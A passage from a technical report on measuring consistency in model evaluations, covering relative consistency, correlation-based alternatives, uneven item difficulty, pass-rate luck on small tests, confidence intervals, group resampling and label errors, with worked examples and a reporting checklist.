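The 90% row matters for threshold rules like the one in ZEST. A model that scores 90% on both versions of a task with 100 shared inputs may get ten inputs wrong under the base description and a different ten wrong under the flip, so passing both guarantees only 80 inputs right under both. If a model scores p on each of k versions, the guaranteed share of inputs it gets right under all of them falls to 1 − k(1 − p). A model that scores 90% on each of ten versions may therefore get no input right under all ten.

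### Relative consistency

Johnson and Marasović proposed relative consistency to show where a joint score falls among those possible at the same accuracy. They imagine a model with the same number of right answers, scattered at random over the test. Relative consistency is the probability that this model's joint score would be no higher than the real one. (The paper's abstract has this the other way round, as the probability that an equally accurate model would do better. The formula and the published scores follow the version given here.)

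With n pairs and a right answers in total, there are C(2n, a) ways to choose which answers are right. The number of ways that leave exactly c pairs fully right is

m(c, a) = C(n, c) × C(n − c, a − 2c) × 2^(a − 2c).

The first factor counts the ways to choose the c fully right pairs. Those pairs account for 2c right answers, so the second factor counts the ways to choose a − 2c other pairs with exactly one right answer each. The last factor counts the ways to choose which half of each of these other pairs is right. Relative consistency is the sum of m over every value of c up to the observed one, divided by C(2n, a).

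For example, suppose a model judges five film reviews, each under a base description and a flip, and gets six of the ten answers right. It must have got both answers right for at least one review and at most three.

| Fully right pairs | Ways | Relative consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 1 × 16 = 80 | 80/210 = 38% |
| 2 | 10 × 3 × 4 = 120 | 200/210 = 95% |
| 3 | 10 × 1 × 1 = 10 | 210/210 = 100% |

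Even the lowest possible joint score gets 38% here, because the sum includes ties and there are so few pairs.

Johnson and Marasović give a larger example with 100 pairs. One model has 65% accuracy and gets 45 pairs fully right, and another has 75% accuracy and gets 55 right. The second is better on both counts, but its relative consistency is only 37.1%, against 93.0% for the first. If correct answers were scattered at random, the first model would get about 42 pairs fully right and the second about 56, so the first is about three pairs above its expected value and the second is about one below. Johnson and Marasović say that someone choosing a model to use should still take the second. The comparison is for researchers who want to know which of two training methods does more to make a model answer related questions consistently.

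### The published scores again

Johnson and Marasović applied the measure to four of the contrast sets that Gardner and colleagues published. The last column of the table was added for this report and is explained below.

| Dataset | Pairs | Accuracy | Joint score | If independent | Relative consistency | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UD English (parsing) | 150 | 55.3% | 17.3% | 30.6% | about 0% | −0.54 |
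| ROPES (cause and effect) | 974 | 40.1% | 17.6% | 16.1% | 97.8% | 0.06 |
| PERSPECTRUM (arguments) | 217 | 88.0% | 78.8% | 77.4% | 97.6% | 0.13 |
| MC-TACO (time) | 646 | 26.0% | 8.0% | 6.8% | 95.2% | 0.06 |

The parser and the ROPES model have almost the same joint score, but the parser is more accurate, so it should have got many more pairs right. Each accuracy is an average of the original and edited scores, and using it assumes that the sampled originals were about as hard as the full test set. If that assumption is slightly wrong, the ROPES figure could change noticeably, but the parser's 13-point shortfall is too large to explain that way.

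Relative consistency, like a significance test, measures how surprising the gap between the joint score and the independent value would be if correct answers were scattered at random. It therefore depends on the number of pairs as well as the size of the gap, and a score near 100% doesn't imply near-perfect consistency. On ROPES, the model scores 97.8% although its joint score is only 1.5 points above the independent value. With 100 pairs instead of 974, the same accuracy and joint score would give about 80%.

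The correlation between being right on one version and being right on the other doesn't have this problem. If both versions have accuracy p, it is

r = (j − p²) / (p − p²),

which is 0 for independent errors and 1 when the model gets every pair entirely right or entirely wrong. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study that compares the errors of vision models with those of people, uses an equivalent correction. In a large test, relative consistency is close to the share of a normal distribution that lies below r√n. For ROPES, r√n is about 2, and about 98% of the distribution lies below 2. The model's success on one version is barely related to its success on the other.

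The dependence on test size affects other conclusions in the paper. In the ROPES experiments on training with whole groups, accuracy and the joint score both rose while relative consistency stayed at 100.0%. Johnson and Marasović take this as improvement without any loss of relative consistency. But with 844 pairs, r would have to drop to about 0.1 before relative consistency fell visibly below 100.0%, so the measure could not show the actual drop in r from 0.40 to 0.34.

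Relative consistency is very sensitive to small changes in accuracy near the middle of its range. On the CondaQA pairs that change what a negation applies to, a change in training raised one model's relative consistency from 17.1% to 30.4%, which the paper calls a large improvement, but left its joint score at 42.86%. The published percentages fit a test of 196 pairs, in which case the only difference would be that the model got 260 answers right after the change, down from 262.

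A simpler option is to rescale the joint score so that its minimum becomes 0% and its maximum 100%. The two models with 65% and 75% accuracy would then score 43% and 20%. *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems* (2024) does something similar for consistency between harder and easier problems, and also calls the result a relative consistency score. GPT-4 Turbo scores 34.8% on the paper's coding problems, and the much weaker Llama2-70B-Chat scores 81.5%. These scores can't be compared with Johnson and Marasović's, so anyone who reports "relative consistency" needs to say which formula they used.

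### Some items are harder than others

Random scattering treats every item as equally hard, as Johnson and Marasović acknowledge. If some pairs are easy and others hard, right answers will cluster in the easy pairs and raise the joint score, even if nothing else connects the two answers in a pair. Suppose the model has the same chance θ of being right on each version of a pair, and θ varies from pair to pair. Then

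j = average of θ² = p² + variance of θ.

Suppose a model has a 95% chance of answering each version correctly in half of 100 pairs, and a 35% chance in the other half. Its accuracy is 65%, but its expected joint score is 51%, not the 42% you would get by squaring the accuracy. Its relative consistency would be above 99.9%.

Real data provide strong evidence that difficulty varies in this way. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, GPT-4.1 answered 70.0% of the GSM8K questions correctly under every wording. If every question were equally hard and errors were independent, a model with the same average accuracy would have done so for only about 36% to 40% of the questions, given more than eight wordings per question.

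*Measured or Real?* (2026) tested models under 32 prompt configurations and treated each configuration as a separate measurement of how hard an item is for a given model. The average over all 32 had a reliability of at least 0.85 (where 1 means no measurement noise) for every model that scored above chance. A single configuration never exceeded 0.65. Items therefore do differ in difficulty for a given model, but one run measures those differences poorly. The differences also partly hold across languages. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) found average correlations of 0.48 and 0.47 between item difficulties in different languages on two benchmarks.

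A high relative consistency is therefore weak evidence of anything beyond uneven difficulty. A low one is usually more informative, because uneven difficulty between pairs pushes the score up. It is less informative when one version is generally harder than the other, because the expected score in the table is then too high. The MC-TACO model scored 38.0% on the original items and 14.0% on the edited ones, so independent errors would give a joint score of 0.38 × 0.14, or 5.3%, rather than the 6.8% in the table. For the parser, this correction only lowers the expected score from 30.6% to 29.8%.

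Paraphrases of the same inputs are a better baseline than randomly scattered errors, because they share much of the difficulty. In the CondaQA reanalysis, a version of UnifiedQA-v2 had nearly the same accuracy on paraphrase pairs (66.3%) as on pairs that change what the negation applies to (66.8%). But its joint score was 58.2% on the paraphrase pairs and 42.9% on the negation pairs, and its relative consistency was 100.0% and 17.1%, respectively. Both kinds of pair include the original passage, so hard passages alone probably don't explain the 15-point gap in joint scores. The model seems to have trouble when the edit can change the answer.

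Larger groups can hide this. The same model's relative consistency was 99.9% on full groups of four passages, but 17.1% and 10.1% on the two kinds of pair that change the meaning. The paper provides a formula for larger groups but recommends pairs, because a high score on one pair within a group can carry over to the whole group.

### Passing or failing by luck

When a test has only a few inputs per task, chance decides many of the passes. Suppose a model's true accuracy on a task, meaning its accuracy over an unlimited supply of similar inputs, is 90%. To reach 90% on 20 inputs it can make at most two errors, and the probability of that is

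0.9²⁰ + 20 × 0.1 × 0.9¹⁹ + 190 × 0.1² × 0.9¹⁸ = 68%.

If it has to pass a flip as well, with 20 separate inputs and the same true accuracy, it succeeds 46% of the time.

| True accuracy on each version | Passes one at 90% | Passes both |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 21% | 4% |
| 85% | 40% | 16% |
| 90% | 68% | 46% |
| 95% | 92% | 85% |

If both versions use the same inputs and the model's errors tend to coincide, its joint pass rate will be higher than the product of its separate pass rates. F1 is noisier than accuracy on the data from Weller and colleagues, because only about eight of a task's 20 passages have an answer.

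Testing on more inputs makes the result more reliable for models whose true accuracy isn't close to the threshold. With 200 inputs, a model at 85% passes one version about 3% of the time, and a model at 95% almost always passes. A model exactly at the 90% threshold still passes only a little more than half the time. If a report gives the average scores as well as the pass rate, readers can see how many tasks were close to the threshold.

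The usual way to put an interval around a score relies on a normal approximation, which works badly for small tests. For 18 right answers out of 20 it gives 77% to 103%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many small tests and found that both this method and ordinary resampling give intervals that are too narrow. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which for s successes in n trials is

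[s + z²/2 ± z√(s(n − s)/n + z²/4)] / (n + z²),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 18 out of 20 it runs from 70% to 97%. It also gives a sensible answer when a model gets nothing right. For the zero out of 25 that Claude Opus 5 scored on the ArchitectureIQ pairs, the normal method gives an interval with no width at all, and the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 13%.

### Resampling whole groups

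Two answers about the same review are not independent pieces of evidence, so an interval for average accuracy should treat the pair as the unit. One way is to resample:

1. Draw as many groups as the test contains, at random and with replacement, and keep all the versions in each group together.
2. Recalculate every score, including the joint score.
3. Repeat this several thousand times, and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

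The Python library *evalci* (2026) does this automatically. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) ranks models by comparing their research proposals in pairs. It drew 1,200 comparisons from 200 groups of six. Resampling whole groups instead of individual comparisons made the intervals 11% to 27% wider and left the ranking unchanged.

The effect can be much larger. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated standard errors that allow for related questions. They were 3.05 times the ordinary standard error on DROP, where thousands of questions concern 588 passages, and 1.10 times on a reading test with only a few questions per passage. For flips, the correction can reduce the standard error instead. If a flip reverses every answer and the model ignores it, the model gets exactly one of the two versions of each review right, so its average accuracy is 50% whichever reviews the evaluator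 draws.

The joint score already has one result per group, so the Wilson interval applies directly if the groups are independent. Often they aren't, because several groups may come from the same passage, original prompt or sentence template. The evaluator should then resample those sources, but resampling also becomes unreliable when there are few of them. Bowyer and colleagues found that even standard errors adjusted for groups were too small in small tests.

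Comparing two models on the same test requires a paired analysis, which Miller recommends because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. Suppose model A gets 120 of 200 groups fully right, model B gets 136, and 110 of those groups are ones both get right. Treating the two scores as separate samples gives a difference of 8 percentage points, plus or minus 9, which could easily be chance. A paired analysis uses the difference within each group, and here only B succeeded on 26 groups and only A on 10. This reduces the margin of error to about 6 points, so B's advantage is unlikely to be chance.

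### Wrong labels

When a reference answer is wrong, a perfect model loses credit for one answer in ordinary scoring and for the whole group in joint scoring. If a share e of the labels is wrong, independently for each version, a perfect model's expected joint score on groups of k is (1 − e)^k. With 5% of labels wrong, that is about 90% on pairs and 60% on groups of ten. A rule that requires at least 90% accuracy on a task is less sensitive to label errors. With 20 inputs and the same error rate, a perfect model would pass about 92% of the time.

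Label errors may be shared across versions of an item or independent, depending on where the labels came from. Paraphrases reuse the base answer, so if that answer is wrong, it is wrong for every version. If 5% of base answers are wrong, the highest joint score a correct model can get stays at 95% however many paraphrases there are. The same holds when a program produces a flip's answers by reversing the base answers. Faulty paraphrases and newly written answers can add separate errors to each version, which lower the maximum score as the number of versions per item grows.

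An error rate of 5% is plausible. *Jais 3* (2026), the report on an Arabic language model, cites an estimate that wrong answer keys limit scores on the ArabicMMLU benchmark to about 96%. If the errors were independent across versions, the limit would be about 92% on pairs and 66% on groups of ten. Grading can be a bigger problem than the answer key. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts examined 152 cases from three benchmarks built from public sources and blamed the benchmark or the grader for 148 of them. After the corrections, average scores rose by 46 points.

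Label errors also persist because later benchmarks copy them from earlier ones, as Land (2026) notes in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*. Land used the answers of 114 models to find suspicious labels on seven benchmarks, and 95% of the 200 most suspicious labels were wrong.

Auditing only the items that models failed can bias scores, because removing false failures but not false successes can only push scores up. The audit in *Jais 3* covered only items that at least one strong model had got wrong, and the paper acknowledges that this misses defects in items that every model got "right". For a joint score, an evaluator should therefore also check every version in a random sample of the groups that models passed.

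### What to report

The following invented example gives enough information to interpret a joint score. A model answers "Is this review positive?" and "Is this review negative?" for each of 200 film reviews, none of them neutral.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Score on each version | Base 91%, flip 88% |
| Joint score, with interval | 82% (76% to 87%) |
| Possible range, and value if errors are independent | 79% to 88%; 80% |
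| Number and size of groups | 200 pairs, each from a different review |
| Threshold | None; each pair counts only if both answers are right |
| Chance level | 25% for guessing, 0% for ignoring the description |
| Human joint score | 94%, from people who answered both versions of 50 pairs |
| Label checks | Two people checked 100 random pairs and found an error in 3 |

The separate scores matter most because readers need them to calculate the range and to tell whether a flipped description was hard or the model ignored the flip. An evaluator who uses a threshold should choose it before seeing the results and report the average score beside it.

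The chance level should cover random guessing and simple strategies, such as always giving the most common answer. For the human score, the same people have to answer every version of an item, preferably with other items in between so that they don't just repeat an answer they remember. Separate averages for each version only give a range for the joint score. In the Quoref contrast sets of Gardner and colleagues, people scored 95.2% on the original items and 88.4% on the edited ones, so the human joint score could be anything from 83.6% to 88.4%.
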